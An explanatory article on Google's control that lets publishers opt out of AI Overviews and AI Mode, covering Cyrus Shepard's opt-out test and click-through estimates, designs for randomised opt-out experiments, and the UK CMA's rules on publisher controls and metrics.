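### What opting out does

Search Console also lets owners exclude a site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. They can't exclude a site from AI Mode and keep it in AI Overviews. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the change generally takes a day or two and does not affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search.

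After a site opts out, Google can still show an AI answer based on other sites, and that answer may resemble what the excluded site says. Opting out also doesn't stop Google from training AI models on the site's content, which is covered by a separate setting called Google-Extended.

An owner who opts out gives up every click that would have come through a link in an AI answer. News sites may lose more. Southern (2026) notes in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google began putting Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews while the opt-out control was rolling out. Sites that opt out could lose that placement too, though Wilson-Beales says Google hasn't confirmed this.

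A single owner therefore has little to gain by leaving AI answers, because readers still get their answer on Google's page and competitors get the links. Even if AI answers reduce traffic to websites overall, each site may do better by staying in. So low use of the control won't show that owners are happy with AI answers.

### The site that opted out

Cyrus Shepard, who writes the search-marketing newsletter Zyppy Signal, opted one site out of Google's AI search and estimated that links in AI answers had a click-through rate of about 0.9%. Schwartz (2026) covered the result for Search Engine Roundtable on 30 October in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*. Shepard (2026) gave a fuller account a few days later in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*.

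The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its total. They fell to zero within an hour of opting out, and Shepard opted back in after 28 days. Search Console didn't yet show AI clicks, so Shepard had to estimate them by comparing the site's total clicks when it appeared in AI answers with its total when it didn't.

The 0.9% click-through rate for AI answers is more than double the site's overall rate of about 0.4%. The site got an estimated 21% of its clicks from AI answers, but the share could be anywhere from about 18% to 28%, because Shepard put the AI click-through rate between 0.7% and 1.1%. The site had also worked to earn links in AI answers, so other sites may get fewer clicks from them.

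Shepard also found that ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while the site appeared in AI answers, and called this a "halo effect". The site is probably too small to show an effect of that size. At a rate of 0.9%, it got 5 to 9 AI clicks a day, which implies roughly 500 to 950 clicks from ordinary results over 28 days. A count that size typically varies by 3% to 5% by chance alone.

The test also can't separate a halo effect from clicks on AI links, because it measures only the change in total clicks. If some readers switched to the site's ordinary listing once the AI links were gone, the AI links had been getting more than 0.9%. Google has since added AI clicks to Search Console, which could help settle this.

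Schwartz reported that when the site opted out of AI answers, the pages seen most often in them dropped in average position, then rose again when the site returned. The drop probably wasn't a penalty for opting out. Links in an AI Overview share its position, usually the top one, so removing them lowers a page's average even if its ordinary listing hasn't moved.

### Opting out as an experiment

Shepard had no comparison group, so a change in Google's rankings during those 28 days would have looked like an effect of opting out. The owner of a large site could avoid this problem by opting out different folders at different times. According to Google's help page, a folder registered separately in Search Console can have its own setting, although PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the control as working only for whole domains.

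The owner would pair folders with similar subjects and traffic, then toss a coin to decide which folder in each pair opts out of AI answers for four weeks. After that, the two would swap. Seasons and ranking changes should affect both groups about equally, so a large difference in clicks would probably come from opting out.

Suppose clicks to the excluded folders fall from 10,000 to 8,700, while clicks to the others fall from 10,000 to 9,900. Opting out has then reduced clicks by about 1,200, or 12%. If the AI report showed 1,800 AI clicks to the excluded folders before the opt-out, a third of those readers still found the site through ordinary results.

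The two groups can still affect each other. When one folder opts out, Google may link to a similar page in another folder of the same site. The second folder then gains clicks, which makes opting out appear to lose more clicks than it does. A group of publishers could reduce this problem by opting out whole sites and choosing each site's opt-out month at random.

Like Shepard's test, these would show what a site gains from its AI links, not how AI answers affect its traffic overall.

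### What would make Google's total checkable

Outsiders could check Google's claim if it published the following:

1. A definition of a click that says whether the total includes Top Stories headlines, ads and visits to YouTube.
2. The number of organic clicks to sites that Google doesn't own, for every quarter since before AI Overviews launched in May 2024, along with the number of searches.
3. Separate counts for AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results.
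4. The number of clicks made by a random group of users who see no AI answers for a year, compared with everyone else.
5. A report by an outside auditor who has checked the counts and the method.

The quarterly counts would show whether websites are getting more or fewer visitors from Google, but only the comparison group would show how much of the change is due to AI. An audit without either would be of little use because it would confirm only the gross total.

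Google has legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. Competitors would like to know how quickly people are moving to AI Mode, and investors could combine such figures with Alphabet's accounts to estimate what each search earns. But Alphabet already publishes the growth rate of paid clicks without giving their number. It could do the same for organic clicks, so that website owners could see whether their combined traffic from Google was growing.

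The risk of manipulation is a better argument against publishing detailed data. If spammers knew which questions produced AI answers and which links people clicked, they could mass-produce pages to match. But neither this risk nor the privacy of individual queries is a reason to withhold a worldwide total. An auditor could examine the sensitive data in confidence and publish only the conclusions, as financial auditors do.

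A comparison group would take AI answers away from some users, who would be worse off if they find them helpful. But the test would need only a small fraction of Google's users, and people in the randomised experiment rated Google just as highly without AI Overviews. The main risk to Google would be an embarrassing result, which gives it an incentive to avoid the test but isn't a good argument against running one.

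### What regulators have required

The UK has gone furthest. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed rules on 3 June 2026 that took effect on 3 December and run until October 2030. The rules cover what Google shows to people in the UK, although Google offers the AI report and the opt-out control worldwide.

The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI answers and from AI training. Google must offer that choice for individual folders and, from 3 March 2027, for single pages. It must not lower publishers' rankings for opting out. Control over single pages would allow better experiments, because a website owner could opt out hundreds of randomly chosen pages.

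Google also has to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics" on how users engage with their content in AI features. The CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* say that these should include impressions, clicks and click-through rate, and a way for publishers to identify the clicks and judge their quality. Search Console totals alone don't identify those clicks, and a shop needs to know which visitors came from an AI answer to see whether they bought anything.

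The CMA's *Publishers roundtable summary 7 July 2025* records that some publishers had wanted more information, including the exact queries and where their links appeared within an AI Overview. OpenAttribution.org's *Publisher Controls CR*, a response to the CMA's later consultation, argues that Google should report on each AI feature separately because combined data "obscures precisely the distinctions publishers need".

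The CMA decided that Google could combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, and said in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that it had not yet seen a "convincing case" for more detailed data or controls. This is a weak point in the rules because if AI Mode links get fewer clicks per impression than AI Overview links, the combined rate will fall as AI Mode grows, even if neither feature changes. An owner could then wrongly conclude that its pages had become less appealing.

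The rules also give each publisher data only about its own content and do not require Google to publish a total for the web. Publishers could pool their figures into an independent sample, but it would represent only those who took part. The CMA can obtain more information than publishers can, because Google must send it compliance reports and it has formal powers to demand evidence. The CMA has also said it may consider further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

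The law firm Steptoe writes in *The tiger awakes* that the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's main law on large technology platforms, does not go as far as the British rules. The Act requires Google to share anonymised search data, including clicks, with rival search engines, but not with publishers. PPC Land reports that the European Commission also opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI.
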